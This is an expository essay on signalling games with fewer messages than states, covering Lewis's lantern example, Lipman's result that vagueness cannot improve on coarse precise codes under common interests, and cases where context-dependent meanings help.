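# Context-dependent and vague messages when there are fewer messages than states

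## The problem and the model used to study it

A speaker often has fewer messages than there are situations to report. For example, height varies continuously, but there are only a few words for it, and an engine warning lamp can only be on or off, though many different things can go wrong in the engine. Game theorists, philosophers and linguists study this problem with a model called the sender-receiver game, in which a sender knows something, a receiver has to act on it, and a message is the only link between them. When there are too few messages, some situations have to share one. It is less obvious whether the messages must also change meaning with context, or lose their sharp boundaries, for the speaker to be as informative as possible.

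The philosopher David Lewis introduced the model in *Convention* (1969) with a story from the American Revolution. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston watches the British troops and hangs lanterns in the belfry for Paul Revere to see: one if the troops set out by land, two if they set out by sea. Two signals suffice for two routes. (The history was a little different. By the account of Old North itself, Revere devised the code, and the lanterns were for riders waiting across the river.)

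The troops may also stay at home, which makes a third state. Lewis's signal for this state is an empty belfry. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) add payoffs to the story in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of theory and experiments. The three states are equally likely, and the sexton and Revere each get 8 if Revere's action fits the state and 0 if it does not. With three signals, they each get 8 every time.

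Suppose the church owns only one lantern. The sexton can show it or leave the belfry dark, which gives him two messages for three states. If he shows it whenever the troops move, Revere correctly goes home when the belfry is dark, but has to guess which alarm to raise when he sees the lantern. Their average payoff is now 16/3, or about 5.3. No other code does better, because two messages can prompt at most two different actions and the three states require three. If the states were not equally likely, the best code would allow mistakes only in the least likely one. If Revere had needed only to wake the countryside, whichever way the troops came, one lantern would have been enough. The loss from having too few messages depends on how many different actions the states require, so counting the states can overstate it.

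### The sender-receiver game

The general form, as Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, sets it out, has four steps.

1. Chance draws a state t. Both players know the possible states and the probability p(t) of each, which is the prior.
2. The sender observes t and chooses a message m from the message set, or vocabulary, M.
3. The receiver observes m but not t, and chooses an action a.
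4. Each player receives a payoff that depends on a and t.

The state is everything the sender knows that may bear on the receiver's decision. The message affects payoffs only through that decision. Nobody can check the message, and it doesn't commit anyone to anything. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

The sender's strategy assigns to each state a message or a lottery over messages. Lim and Wu (2023), in *Vague language and context dependence*, call this strategy the sender's language. The receiver's strategy assigns an action to each message. The two strategies form an equilibrium if, in each state, the sender uses only messages that are best for her given the receiver's strategy; the receiver responds to each message with an action that is best for him given his beliefs; and he derives those beliefs from the prior and the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

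The one-lantern code passes this test. When Revere sees the lantern, he thinks land and sea are equally likely, so the best he can do is raise either alarm, say the one for land. On a night when the troops go by sea, the sexton then gets 0 whether or not he shows the lantern, so he has no reason to depart from the code.

Every game of this kind also has an uninformative equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling. Suppose the sexton tosses a coin each night and lights the lantern on heads, whatever the troops are doing. Revere learns nothing from the lantern, so he does best to ignore it, and since he ignores it, the sexton does no worse by tossing the coin. In the lantern game, babbling yields 8/3, about 2.7, which is half of what the one-lantern code yields. Blume and colleagues explain that the standard refinements, which discard equilibria that rest on implausible beliefs, do not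 remove babbling, because messages have no direct effect on payoffs and the sender can use every message while conveying nothing.

Equilibrium also doesn't determine which message means what. Revere could just as well have used two lanterns for land and one for sea. Blume (2021), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, observes that permuting the messages in any equilibrium gives another equilibrium, and he concludes that communication becomes plausible only if the players bring some language with them. He describes an earlier remedy by the economist Joseph Farrell, who assumed that players always have spare words with commonly understood meanings. A spare word is credible if the senders it describes, and only they, would gain from being believed. When the players want the same thing, this test rules out babbling. But it requires a rich stock of unused words, which a speaker with a short vocabulary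 lacks.

The sender and receiver have common interests when they receive the same payoff u(a, t) from every action a in every state t. With enough messages, they then have an equilibrium in which the sender fully reveals the state. Most work on short vocabularies assumes common interests, and Lipman (2025) explains why in *Why is Language Vague?*. A speaker whose aims differ from the listener's may want to hide something, and so may be unclear for reasons unrelated to a shortage of words. Lipman doubts that this motive is the main reason everyday language is vague, so he rules it out by assuming common interests.

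The assumption also supplies a single yardstick. If σ(m | t) is the probability that the sender uses message m in state t, and a(m) is the receiver's response, both players expect

V = Σ p(t) · σ(m | t) · u(a(m), t),

where the sum runs over all states and messages. Any pair of strategies that makes V as large as possible is an equilibrium, because a change that helped one player would help the other too. The sender's half of such a pair is an optimal language. Where interests conflict no common V exists, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that even an unlimited vocabulary may then carry only limited information.

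Theorists usually let the set of messages, M, be as large as anyone could need. Wolitzky shows that one message for each possible response by the receiver, including randomised responses, is always enough. A limited vocabulary has fewer messages than there are states. Lipman regards this as the realistic case, because there are uncountably many possible heights but only finitely many words that one can utter in less than a century.

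### Coarse, vague, ambiguous and literally vague

A coarse message covers several states and has a sharp boundary around them. "He is above six feet" is coarse because it is less informative than "he is six foot two", but the heights it covers are clear, and Lipman insists that it is not vague. The single lantern, shown whenever the troops move, is also coarse.

"He is tall" is vague because no exact height separates tall people from the rest. Philosophers illustrate this with the sorites paradox. A ten-foot person is tall, and anyone within a thousandth of an inch of a tall person's height is also tall. Applying the second premise repeatedly leads to the conclusion that a person one inch high is tall. Lipman formalises a vague language as one in which the sender randomises between messages in at least one state. For example, a speaker might be more likely to say "tall" the taller the person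 is, but only sometimes say it at middling heights. The listener then cannot infer a definite set of heights from the word.

The sexton would be vague in this sense if he showed the lantern when the troops go by land, left the belfry dark when they stay at home, and tossed a coin to choose between the two signals when they go by sea. Revere's best responses are then to raise the land alarm if he sees the lantern and to go home if he doesn't, and the pair's average payoff is again 16/3. The coin toss doesn't change the average, which fits Lipman's theorem that under common interests randomising never beats the best language without it.

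Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, object to defining vagueness as randomising, and compare Lipman's account with a Bayesian one on which vague words can be strictly more informative than precise ones. They argue that Lipman conflates using a word vaguely with using a vague word. Their example is a mathematician who switches at random between "x ≤ y" and "y ≥ x", although neither formula is vague. Lipman replies that words have no meaning apart from their use, and that the mathematician's readers would understand him perfectly well. He also says that he never proposed randomising as the right definition of vagueness, only as the one that standard models can express. The example does show that randomising between synonyms doesn't make a message less precise, but this matters little for the present problem, because a speaker with fewer messages than states has none to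 spare for synonyms.

An ambiguous message refers to one state in one context and a different state in another. For example, "football" means one game in London and another in Dallas. The word may be precise within each city, and a listener who knows where the speaker is can tell which game they mean.

Lim and Wu broaden the notion of vagueness to include such cases. They divide the state into a feature, which the words literally describe, and a context, which the words do not mention. In their example, Bob has given a talk at a conference and asks Alice, "How was my talk?" The feature is her opinion of the talk, and the context is whether she has time to discuss it. She replies as follows.

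| | Alice has time | Alice is in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| She likes the research | "It was interesting" | "It was interesting" |
| She has doubts | "Here are a few things you could try" | "It was interesting" |

Alice never randomises, so her language is precise by Lipman's definition, but Bob still cannot tell from "It was interesting" whether she liked the research. Lim and Wu call a language literally vague if it is vague in Lipman's sense, or if the features that a message covers change with the context. Formally, the second condition holds if, for some distinct features f and f′ and distinct contexts c and c′, the sender uses the same message in (f, c) as in (f′, c′) but a different one in (f, c′). In the example, f is having doubts and c is being in a hurry. The condition can also be checked in the table. In a language without literal vagueness or randomising, the states that share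 a message always form a full rectangle, meaning some set of features combined with some set of contexts. "It was interesting" fails this test because it fills three of the four cells.

Words can depend on context without being literally vague. Lim and Wu mention the man called Mark Twain on some occasions and Samuel Langhorne Clemens on others. The choice of name may reveal the occasion, but both names always refer to him.

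Lim and Wu's definition of literal vagueness covers both blurred boundaries and sharp boundaries that shift with context. This partly explains their apparent disagreement with Lipman. He counts a language as precise even if "tall" means above 15 inches for a newborn and above six foot ten for a professional basketball player, provided both parties know which kind of person they are discussing. Under Lim and Wu's definition, that language is literally vague.

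Contexts differ in whether they matter to the decision. For example, when a nurse reports that a patient has a fever, the patient's age is a payoff-relevant context, because the same temperature can call for different treatment in a newborn and an adult. The patient's room number is payoff-irrelevant if the right treatment for a given temperature is the same in every room, but it may still carry information, since fevers may be more common in some rooms than in others.

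Lim and Wu offer several reasons why a speaker might not simply add words for the context. People with different native languages may share little beyond facial expressions or emoticons, which describe little besides moods. Some contexts concern the conversation itself, such as how many colour words the speaker knows, and people seldom discuss those. Or a question may restrict the answer, as Bob's does. That last reason is the weakest, since Alice could tell Bob that she is in a hurry. Lim and Wu suggest that saying so may be awkward, but that is not quite the same as lacking the words to say it.

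### Indicative and imperative meaning

Lewis noticed that a signal in his game has two readings. Two lanterns are a signal *that* the troops are coming by sea, and equally a signal *to* raise the alarm for the sea route. *Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2009) builds on this distinction. The indicative meaning of a message is what it conveys about the state, which in the simplest case is the set of states in which the sender uses it. The imperative meaning is the action it leads the receiver to take.

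The distinction between indicative and imperative meaning is useful when there is only one lantern, though it seems unnecessary with enough signals because the two then correspond closely. The lantern's indicative meaning is "by land or by sea", and its imperative meaning is "raise the alarm for land". An onlooker who watched only Revere would conclude that the lantern meant land, and would be wrong about the sexton's code.

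Both meanings are still definite in that case, but a meaning can be indefinite if the listener does not know which words the speaker has. A customer who knows the word "burgundy" would not call burgundy "red", but a customer who doesn't know it might. A tailor who cannot tell the customers apart has to compromise between the two meanings. The published version, by Blume and Board (2013), treats the set of messages that each person can use and understand as private information, and finds that communication generally remains possible, though sometimes badly impaired.

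"Vague" has more than one meaning in this literature. Blume and Board say in the 2009 draft that messages may be vague when they indicate sets of states instead of single ones, which is not vagueness in Lipman's terms. They add that such pooling has an exact boundary.

### The question and the evidence for it

Suppose a sender has fewer messages than states, and the sender and receiver want the same outcome. Whatever rule the sender follows, at least one message must be used in two or more states. An optimal language might consist of coarse messages whose meanings are wide but fixed. Or it might require the sender to vary the features that a message covers with the context, or to randomise. The answer depends on whether the context changes the right decision and on who knows the context, and it may change if the sender and receiver want different things.

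A theorist who knows the states, the payoffs and the vocabulary can work out an optimal language. Players may not end up speaking it, because the same game also has babbling and other poor equilibria. Experiments can show what happens in practice, since the experimenter fixes the payoffs and the messages and records how people or artificial agents use them. In *David Lewis in the lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) found that small groups playing Lewis's game can quickly develop conventions about what the signals mean, without any explicit agreement. Deployed AI systems offer a third kind of evidence, with less control. An observer can record what a system reports in a situation that its vocabulary does not name, but usually has to infer what information the system had and what its training rewarded. The reports are therefore better evidence of how the system behaves than of whether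 it uses its vocabulary well.

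## Theory: a short vocabulary calls for coarse messages, not vague ones

When sender and receiver want the same outcome, Lipman's theorem on randomising holds however few messages the sender has. With few messages she may have to be coarse, but she gains nothing from being vague in Lipman's sense.

### Why randomising cannot help

A pure strategy involves no randomising. The sender's assigns one message to every state, and the receiver's assigns one action to every message. A mixed strategy is a lottery over pure strategies, and its support consists of the pure strategies that the lottery may select. (A lottery over whole codes comes to the same thing as a separate lottery in each state.)

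Let V(σ₁, σ₂) be the payoff both players expect when the sender uses the mixed strategy σ₁ and the receiver uses σ₂, and let V* be the highest payoff any pair of strategies can reach. Lipman proves in his Theorem 1 that if (σ₁, σ₂) reaches V*, then every pair of pure strategies (s₁, s₂) in its support is an equilibrium that also yields V*. He calls the proof almost trivial.

1. Hold σ₂ fixed. V* is then an average of the payoffs V(s₁, σ₂) from the pure strategies in the support of σ₁, each weighted by its probability. None of these payoffs can exceed V*, because V* is the maximum. Their average can therefore equal V* only if every one of them does.
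2. Now hold one such s₁ fixed. V(s₁, σ₂) is itself an average of the payoffs V(s₁, s₂) over the support of σ₂, and the same reasoning gives V(s₁, s₂) = V*.
3. The pair (s₁, s₂) therefore reaches the maximum, and under common interests any pair that does so is an equilibrium.

If the support contains infinitely many pure strategies, the result holds for almost all of them. If no pair of strategies reaches the highest payoff, the same averaging shows that for every mixed pair some pure pair does at least as well.

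The argument does not depend on the number of messages, so the theorem also covers a vocabulary with fewer messages than states, the only case where vagueness might have been expected to help. Randomising is harmless only if both messages serve equally well in the state where the sender randomises, as they did for the sexton who tossed a coin when the troops went by sea.

A pure strategy can depend on the context as well as on the feature. So although the sender never needs to randomise, Theorem 1 leaves open whether Alice should let "It was interesting" cover different opinions on different occasions. (Lipman has a second theorem, about states that call for the same actions, which bears on contexts that don't matter to the decision.)

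### Two words at the airport

In Lipman's example, the listener has to collect a Mr. X from the airport. The speaker knows Mr. X's height and can describe it with one of only two words. There are n other travellers, and everyone's height is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The listener cannot measure anyone, but he can see who is taller than whom. He approaches one person, and both players get 1 if it is Mr. X and 0 if it isn't.

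The best language uses one word, say "short", when Mr. X is below the median height of the population, and "tall" when he is above it. The listener then approaches the shortest person or the tallest. To see why the cutoff is at the median, let F(h) be the share of the population shorter than h. A man of height h is the tallest person present with probability F(h)ⁿ and the shortest with probability (1 − F(h))ⁿ. The first probability is larger exactly when F(h) is above one half. Lipman shows that when the listener knows only that Mr. X is above some cutoff, the chance of success falls with each step down the height ranking, so the listener should approach the tallest person.

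With this language and two other travellers, the listener finds him with probability 7/12, or about .583, compared with 1/3 without a description. For n other travellers the probability is (2 − 2⁻ⁿ)/(n + 1), so in a large crowd two words almost double the listener's chance.

Now suppose that the speaker is vague. Heights are uniform between 0 and 1, and she says "tall" with probability h when Mr. X's height is h. The listener should still approach the tallest person when he hears "tall" and the shortest when he hears "short", but with two other travellers he now succeeds only half the time. At every height except the median, one of the two words gives him a strictly better chance of finding Mr. X, and that chance falls whenever she happens to say the other.

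Lipman also describes a poor equilibrium of this game, again with two other travellers and uniformly distributed heights. The speaker uses one word for middling heights, between about .21 and .79, and another for both extremes. The listener approaches the person of middle height when he hears the first word, and randomises between the tallest and the shortest when he hears the second. They succeed with probability of about .43. Only the listener randomises and the speaker's code is perfectly sharp, so this mixed equilibrium is not an example of a vague language.

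The players can escape from it by taking turns changing their strategies. If the listener always approaches the tallest person on hearing the word for extremes, the players' success rate stays at .43. The speaker can then raise it to .48 by using that word only for heights above 2/3. Next, the listener can raise it to .56 by approaching the shortest person on hearing the other word, and the speaker can raise it to .583 by moving the cutoff to the median.

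### Dividing a line

The airport problem has an unusual payoff, because a near miss earns nothing. In many other problems, a small error does less harm than a large one. Suppose the state t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the sender has n messages, the receiver chooses a number a, and both players lose (a − t)².

The sender should choose the message that leads to the action closest to the state, whatever actions the n messages lead to. Each message therefore covers an interval, and the boundary between two neighbouring intervals lies halfway between their actions. The receiver learns only which interval the state is in, and minimises the expected squared error by choosing the average state in that interval. This average is the midpoint because the states are equally likely. Each boundary is then equally far from the midpoints on either side of it, so neighbouring intervals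 have the same width, and all n intervals must have width 1/n.

An interval of width w contributes w³/12 to the expected loss, which is the integral of x² from −w/2 to w/2. Adding up n intervals of width 1/n gives

expected loss = n · (1/n)³ / 12 = 1/(12n²).

With one message, which conveys nothing, the loss is 1/12. Two messages reduce it to 1/48, and each further doubling of the vocabulary divides it by four. If people's heights were spread evenly over a 60-centimetre range, the typical (root-mean-square) error would be about 8.7 centimetres with two words and 2.9 with six.

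Vagueness increases the expected loss here too. If the sender has two messages and says "high" with probability t in state t, the receiver's best responses are 2/3 for "high" and 1/3 for "low", and the expected loss is 1/18. The improvement over silence is less than half of what a sharp boundary at 1/2 achieves with the same two words.

### States with several dimensions

*Voronoi Languages* (Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel, 2009) extends this analysis to states with several dimensions, such as a sensation with a shape, size, colour and temperature. It assumes that the sender and receiver have common interests and that their loss grows with the distance between the state and the receiver's interpretation of the message. Each word then has a prototype, which is the receiver's interpretation of it. The sender uses the word whose prototype is nearest to the state, and each prototype is the receiver's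 best estimate of the state given that word. The resulting division of the state space is a Voronoi tessellation.

Each word covers a convex region with flat boundaries, so a word that covers two states also covers every state on the straight line between them. The regions have this shape because the points nearer to one prototype than to another all lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the two, and a word's region is the overlap of several such half-spaces. For this class of games, Jäger and colleagues also strengthen Lipman's result by proving that any language with real randomising is strictly worse than some pure one.

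Not every Voronoi language is the best one. If states are spread evenly over a unit square and the sender has two words, she can cut the square into two equal rectangles, for an expected squared error of 5/48, or about .104. She can also cut it along a diagonal, for an error of 1/9, or about .111. Both languages are equilibria in which each player has a unique best response. The diagonal words are less useful, though their boundary is just as sharp. (Neither diagonal word gives a definite range for width or height taken separately, but Lipman still counts such a language as precise.)

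Jäger and colleagues then ask which languages would survive in a population where more successful strategies spread, and find that the diagonal language would not. But on a rectangle whose long side is less than about 1.22 times its short side, a population can settle on cutting the short side in half even though cutting the long side would be better. Evolution can therefore leave speakers with an inefficient language. These inefficient languages still have sharp boundaries, so the result doesn't explain vagueness.

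In the model, the receiver hears every word correctly. *Effects of noise on the grammar of language* adds a risk that the receiver confuses similar words. It finds that the sender may then do better to use words for average states less often and emphasize extreme states.

### Which states get the narrow words

Equal intervals are best when all states are equally likely and errors cost the same everywhere. Neither is usually true. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, study the first complication. A salesman learns what a client needs and describes it to an engineer, but they can learn only K words between them. Their code divides the possible problems into K groups, one for each word. After hearing a word, the engineer still has to find out which problem in the group the client has, and this diagnosis costs more if the group is larger. If word k covers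 nₖ problems and comes up with probability pₖ, the expected cost is

D = Σ pₖ · d(nₖ),

where d is an increasing function. For example, the salesman might be a general practitioner and the engineer a specialist, who has more diagnosing to do when the referral is imprecise.

In the best code, broader words cover rarer problems. *Codes in Organizations* (2005), an earlier draft, proves this by supposing that a broad word contains a common problem and a narrow word contains a rare one. Swapping these problems keeps both words the same size but makes the broad word less frequent and the narrow one more frequent. This lowers the expected cost, so the original code cannot have been the best.

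Suppose there are three problems, with probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter, and only two words to describe them. Diagnosis costs 1 for each problem that the chosen word covers. Grouping the two rare problems under one word gives an expected cost of 1.5, while grouping the common problem with a rare one gives 1.75.

Crémer and colleagues describe this result as using precise words for frequent events and vague words for unusual ones. By "vague" they mean broad. Their model assumes that each code is a partition, with every problem falling under exactly one word, so the result is evidence about how to draw sharp boundaries but not about whether boundaries should be sharp.

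Words with sharp boundaries can still cause misunderstandings if two groups draw those boundaries differently. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed everyone aboard. According to the account that Crémer and colleagues cite, one of several misunderstandings was that the Air Force took "aircraft" to include helicopters and Army pilots did not. A common code avoids such failures, but because it has to suit both groups' problems, it fits each group's own problems less well than a specialised code would.

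Sobel (2016), in *Broad Terms and Organizational Codes*, objects that the cost in this model depends only on how many states a word covers, not on how different they are. Suppose almost all the probability lies near the two ends of a scale. The lowest-cost code then uses one word for "very low or very high" and another for the wide, rarely needed middle. This may suit an engineer who will go on to find the exact state, but it would be useless to someone who had to act at once, because the first word wouldn't tell them whether the state was low or high.

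In Sobel's model, the receiver chooses an action straight away, as in the squared-loss problem. If higher states consistently call for higher actions, some optimal language has words that each cover an interval. Sobel also proves that letting the sender randomise would not reduce the loss, which agrees with Lipman. But broad words no longer always go with rare states. In one of his examples, the states are uniform on [0, 1], the ideal action is the state plus one half, and actions cannot exceed 1. The best boundary between two words is at 1/3, although all states are equally likely. Every state above one half calls for the same action, so distinguishing among high states is less useful than distinguishing among low ones.

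Words for rarer states again cover wider ranges if losses depend only on the distance between action and state and grow ever faster with it, and if states become steadily rarer in one direction. For example, if the probability density falls linearly from 2 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1 and the loss is squared, the best boundary is at about .38. The word for low states covers the narrower range, and the sender uses it about 62 per cent of the time.

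So far, every word has taken the same effort to use. Dilmé (2018), in *Optimal Languages*, lets words differ in length or complexity, so the sender must balance precision against the effort of speaking. The sender then uses simple words for likely states. If the words are all about equally complex, likely states also get the more precise words, as in the firm codes. But if the states are about equally likely, the simple words are broad and the complex ones precise. When Dilmé derives the effort of using a word from the length of the shortest efficient coding, all words are equally precise, whatever the distribution of states. Whether rare states get broad words therefore depends on the effort each word takes, as well as on the loss from mistakes.

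### "Around 40"

Égré and Spector seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Lipman's. They count a word as vague if its literal meaning contains an open threshold. "Around 40 people came" is true if the number lies between 40 − t and 40 + t, where t is left unspecified. In their example, the speaker isn't sure how many people came and wants the listener's beliefs to be as close as possible to her own. Attendance is a multiple of ten from 0 to 80, and before she speaks the listener thinks all nine values are equally likely.

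The listener doesn't know t either, and treats its possible values as equally likely. An attendance of 40 fits "around 40" for any value of t, but an attendance of 10 fits only if t is at least 30. By Bayes' rule, his beliefs therefore peak at 40 and fall off on both sides. "Between 10 and 70" gives him a flat distribution instead. The table shows the probability of each attendance figure.

| | 0, 80 | 10, 70 | 20, 60 | 30, 50 | 40 |
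|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's beliefs | 0 | .01 | .01 | .16 | .64 |
| Listener's, after "around 40" | .04 | .08 | .12 | .16 | .20 |
| Listener's, after "between 10 and 70" | 0 | .14 | .14 | .14 | .14 |

Égré and Spector measure the gap between the speaker's beliefs P and the listener's beliefs Q with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P(k) · log(P(k)/Q(k)), which is zero when the two match. The divergence is .65 for "around 40" and .89 for "between 10 and 70", so the vague message is more informative. No other interval does better. A narrower interval rules out numbers that the speaker thinks possible, which makes the divergence infinite.

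The result depends heavily on that measure. "Between 30 and 50" would contain 96 per cent of the speaker's probability, but the message counts as infinitely bad because it excludes the other 4 per cent. Égré and Spector defend this as a requirement of truthfulness. The result also depends on the listener wanting to know the whole shape of the speaker's beliefs. If he only had to name a number and were penalised by the squared error, he would choose 40 after either message, and "around" would have no advantage.

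Égré and Spector explain that the two results are compatible. A speaker who always says "around 40" when she holds these beliefs follows a pure strategy. Her language is therefore precise by Lipman's definition, although "around" is vague by theirs.

In a 2025 postscript, Lipman replies by treating the speaker's beliefs as the state. If she could report her probabilities directly, she could divide the possible beliefs into sharply bounded sets and use one message for each. By Theorem 1, the best division of this kind does at least as well as any language that uses "around". Égré and Spector allow only statements about intervals as precise alternatives, and accept that the case for vague words would disappear if speakers could also state their full probabilities. They leave out statements of full probabilities because these are cumbersome, and say that a complete account would have to include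 a penalty for using them. Lipman agrees that his theorem describes real speakers poorly here, but takes this as support for his original complaint that standard models cannot represent whatever makes vague language easier.

The exchange does not change the answer for a sender with a short, fixed list of messages. If "around 40" is on the list, she should use it for a definite set of beliefs, and a listener who knows her rule can infer more from it than its literal meaning. The listener in the example responds only to the literal meaning. Égré and Spector also sketch a version in which speaker and listener repeatedly adjust to each other, and note that the speaker may well end up with a pure strategy.

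### Memory, learning and search

Vague words may be easier to use than precise ones, because it would be hard to remember a separate cutoff for "tall" for every kind of person. Lipman replies that this difficulty should be compared with the difficulty of remembering a vague meaning, which nobody has modelled. Economists do have models in which complicated rules take more effort to follow, but people in those models would save effort by using fewer words, and Theorem 1 applies however few words they use.

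Another suggestion is that vagueness comes from learning. A newcomer who hears people under 5 foot 5 called short and people over 6 foot 6 called tall can't tell where between those heights the boundary is. Lipman finds this plausible for words like "nice" and "red", but not for height, because the newcomer could look up the cutoff in a dictionary and measure people.

Another argument starts from the fact that people use the same word slightly differently. In *Vagueness Facilitates Search*, van Deemter imagines that one of the Emperor of China's 1,000 eunuchs has stolen a diamond, and that a dying witness says only that the thief is tall. If the Emperor takes "tall" to mean above average height, he searches the 500 men who qualify in arbitrary order and expects to find the thief after about 250. But if the witness had a looser standard and the thief is below average, the Emperor searches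 all 500 without finding him and then about 250 of the rest, for a total of about 750. He would have done better without the clue, since a random search of all 1,000 takes about 500.

Suppose instead that the Emperor recognises borderline cases. Of the 1,000 men, 100 are definitely tall, 400 are doubtful and 500 are definitely not tall, and the thief is equally likely to be definitely tall or doubtful. If the Emperor starts with the definitely tall men, he expects to search about 175 men. Searching from the tallest downwards would be faster still if taller men are more likely to be called tall.

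Van Deemter shows that a listener should allow for borderline cases when he doesn't know the speaker's cutoff. This explains how people cope with mismatched meanings, but it doesn't show that a shared vague language is better than a shared sharp one. His figures fit a witness who calls all of the 100 clearly tall men tall, and each doubtful man tall with probability one quarter, so that he uses the word for 200 men on average. If he and the Emperor had agreed that "tall" meant the tallest 200, he would have used the word just as often, and the Emperor would have had only about 100 men to search.

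The theorem leaves much of ordinary speech unexplained. Someone can know a woman's height to the centimetre and still be unsure whether she counts as tall. A sender using an optimal code for heights would be unsure only at a boundary, if at all. People will say "about a hundred" even when they know that 103 guests came. They could also agree on a cutoff for "tall", as lawmakers do for "child", but outside the law they hardly ever do.

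Lipman thinks that the models are missing something, not that every society has put up with an inefficient language for thousands of years. The abstract of his paper reads, in full, "I don't know." He suggests that speakers may be unable to foresee every situation in which a listener will rely on their words. Contracts, for example, demand "appropriate care" because the parties cannot list everything that might happen. He also suggests that people may have a vague view of the world, rather than a precise view that they report vaguely. In his model the sender always knows exactly what she has observed, and he knows of no model without this assumption.

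## Theory: contexts that do not change the best action

A sender gains nothing by randomising, but her choice of message can still follow a fixed rule that depends on the context. Some contexts do not change the receiver's best action. The sender never needs to take such a context into account if only she sees it, but if the receiver sees it too, it can help them communicate more with few messages.

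### When only the sender sees the context

Suppose the sexton has one lantern and is hungry on half of all nights. The troops' movement is the feature, and his hunger is the context. Revere can't tell whether the sexton is hungry, and the hunger doesn't affect which alarm Revere should raise. When the sexton is not hungry, he shows the lantern if the troops move and leaves the belfry dark if they stay. When he is hungry, he does the reverse. Revere therefore learns nothing from the lantern, just as if the sexton had tossed a coin, and their average payoff falls from 16/3 to 8/3.

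Theorem 2 in Lipman's paper covers all cases of this kind. He calls two states equivalent if the players rank the receiver's actions in the same order in both. If some pair of strategies reaches the highest possible payoff, V*, then so does some equilibrium in which the sender never randomises and sends the same message in equivalent states. The proof builds on Theorem 1.

1. By Theorem 1, some pair of pure strategies reaches V*. Suppose that in this pair the sender uses message m in state h and m′ in an equivalent state h′.
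2. The two messages must lead to equally good actions in both states. If m led to a better action than m′ in h, it would also do so in h′, because the rankings agree, and the sender would gain by using m there.
3. Now pick one state from each group of equivalent states, and let the sender use that state's message throughout the group. If the receiver responds as before, the payoff is still V*.
4. No pair of strategies can do better than V*, so the new pair is an equilibrium.

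Two states with the same feature are equivalent if they differ only in a context that doesn't affect the ranking, so the sender can ignore the context. This is true even if the context is correlated with the feature. For example, the sexton may miss supper more often when the troops are moving, but he can see the troops, so he doesn't need to infer their movements from his missed suppers.

Lipman uses the theorem to answer the suggestion that words are vague because listeners don't know which rule a speaker is following. If the rule depends on something irrelevant that only the speaker sees, the players could do at least as well without that dependence. (The argument assumes that the same messages are available in every context, so it doesn't apply if the speaker's secret is which words she knows.)

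The theorem assumes that the context leaves the whole ranking of actions unchanged, but a context can change the ranking without changing the best action. Suppose a nurse has two signals for telling a pharmacist which of three equally common illnesses, A, B or C, a patient has. Each illness has its own drug, which cures it at any age. For children with B, the drug for A works half as well as the drug for B. For adults with B, the drug for C works half as well. Any other mismatched drug is useless. Half of the patients are children, and only the nurse knows the patient's age.

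Two signals can prompt only two drugs. If the nurse ignores age, her best code uses one signal for the drug for A and the other for the drug for C, and always uses the same signal for patients with B. This achieves .75 of a cure on average. If she signals for the drug for A when a child has B and the drug for C when an adult has B, the average rises to .83. The patient's age never changes which drug is best, but it changes which is second-best, and with only two signals some patients get their second-best drug. In the examples that follow, an action is either right or wrong, so a context that doesn't change the best action doesn't change the ranking of actions at all.

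### When both see the context

The proof of Theorem 2 fails if the receiver also sees the context, because he can then respond to the same message differently in different contexts. A message that works well for a feature in one context may work badly for it in another.

The sexton still has only one lantern. Suppose everyone in Boston can see one of three equally likely things each night: a low tide, which means the troops can't go by sea; a flooded road, which means they can't go by land; or soldiers marching out of their barracks, which means they aren't staying at home. In each case the two remaining possibilities are equally likely.

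If each signal has a fixed meaning, two of the three movements must share a signal. Suppose the lantern means "land or sea" and a dark belfry means "home". When the tide is low or the road is flooded, Revere can work out which route the lantern refers to. When soldiers are marching out, he always sees the lantern and has to guess, so he is right half the time. His success rate is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. No other fixed code does better, because any two movements that share a signal are both possible in one of the three contexts.

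If the sexton varies the code with the context, Revere is always right.

| | Low tide | Flooded road | Soldiers marching out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | lantern | impossible | lantern |
| Sea | impossible | lantern | dark |
| Home | dark | dark | impossible |

Only the signal for sea changes. The lantern means sea when the road is flooded, but when soldiers are marching out it means land, and a dark belfry means sea. This language is precise in Lipman's sense but literally vague in Lim and Wu's.

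The benefit depends on who can see the context.

| Who sees the context | Revere's best success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2/3 |
| Only the sexton | 2/3 |
| Only Revere | 5/6 |
| Both | 1 |

If Revere can't see the context, the pair can do no better than in the original one-lantern game. If only Revere can see it, the sexton has to use a fixed code, but Revere can combine the signal with the context. Letting the meaning of the signals change with the context provides the last gain, from 5/6 to 1.

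A context can also help if it makes a movement unlikely without ruling it out. Suppose that in each context the unlikely movement has probability ε and the other two share the rest equally. The code in the table, with the unlikely movement added to either signal, succeeds with probability 1 − ε. The best fixed code succeeds with probability 5/6 − ε/2. If ε is .1, the success rates are .90 and .78. The difference disappears when ε reaches 1/3, because the context then carries no information.

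Having fewer messages than features isn't enough to make it useful for meanings to vary with context, even if both players see the context. Suppose a hotel guest rings a bell to order tea or coffee at breakfast, and beer or wine at dinner. One ring can always mean "tea or beer" and two rings "coffee or wine", and the waiter will still bring the right drink. One ring is ambiguous, since it means tea in the morning and beer in the evening, but it isn't literally vague. A guest who had lost track of the time could still use the code correctly.

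### How many messages fixed meanings need

A general rule explains the difference between the lantern and bell examples. It uses a graph with one point for each feature, where two points are linked if some context allows both features. In the lantern example, all three points are linked. In the bell example, the only links are between tea and coffee and between beer and wine.

With fixed meanings, two linked features can't share a message, because the receiver couldn't tell them apart in the context that allows both. If no linked features share a message, each message leaves only one possibility in any context, and the receiver never makes a mistake. The number of messages the sender needs is therefore the graph's chromatic number, which is the fewest colours needed to colour its points so that linked points always differ. This number is three for the lantern and two for the bell.

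If meanings can change with the context, the sender only has to distinguish the features possible in the current context. The number of messages she needs is the largest number of features possible in any one context, which is two in both examples. This can be much smaller than the number of colours but never larger, because the features in one context are all linked to one another. If there are ten features and every pair has its own context, she needs ten messages with fixed meanings but only two with context-dependent meanings.

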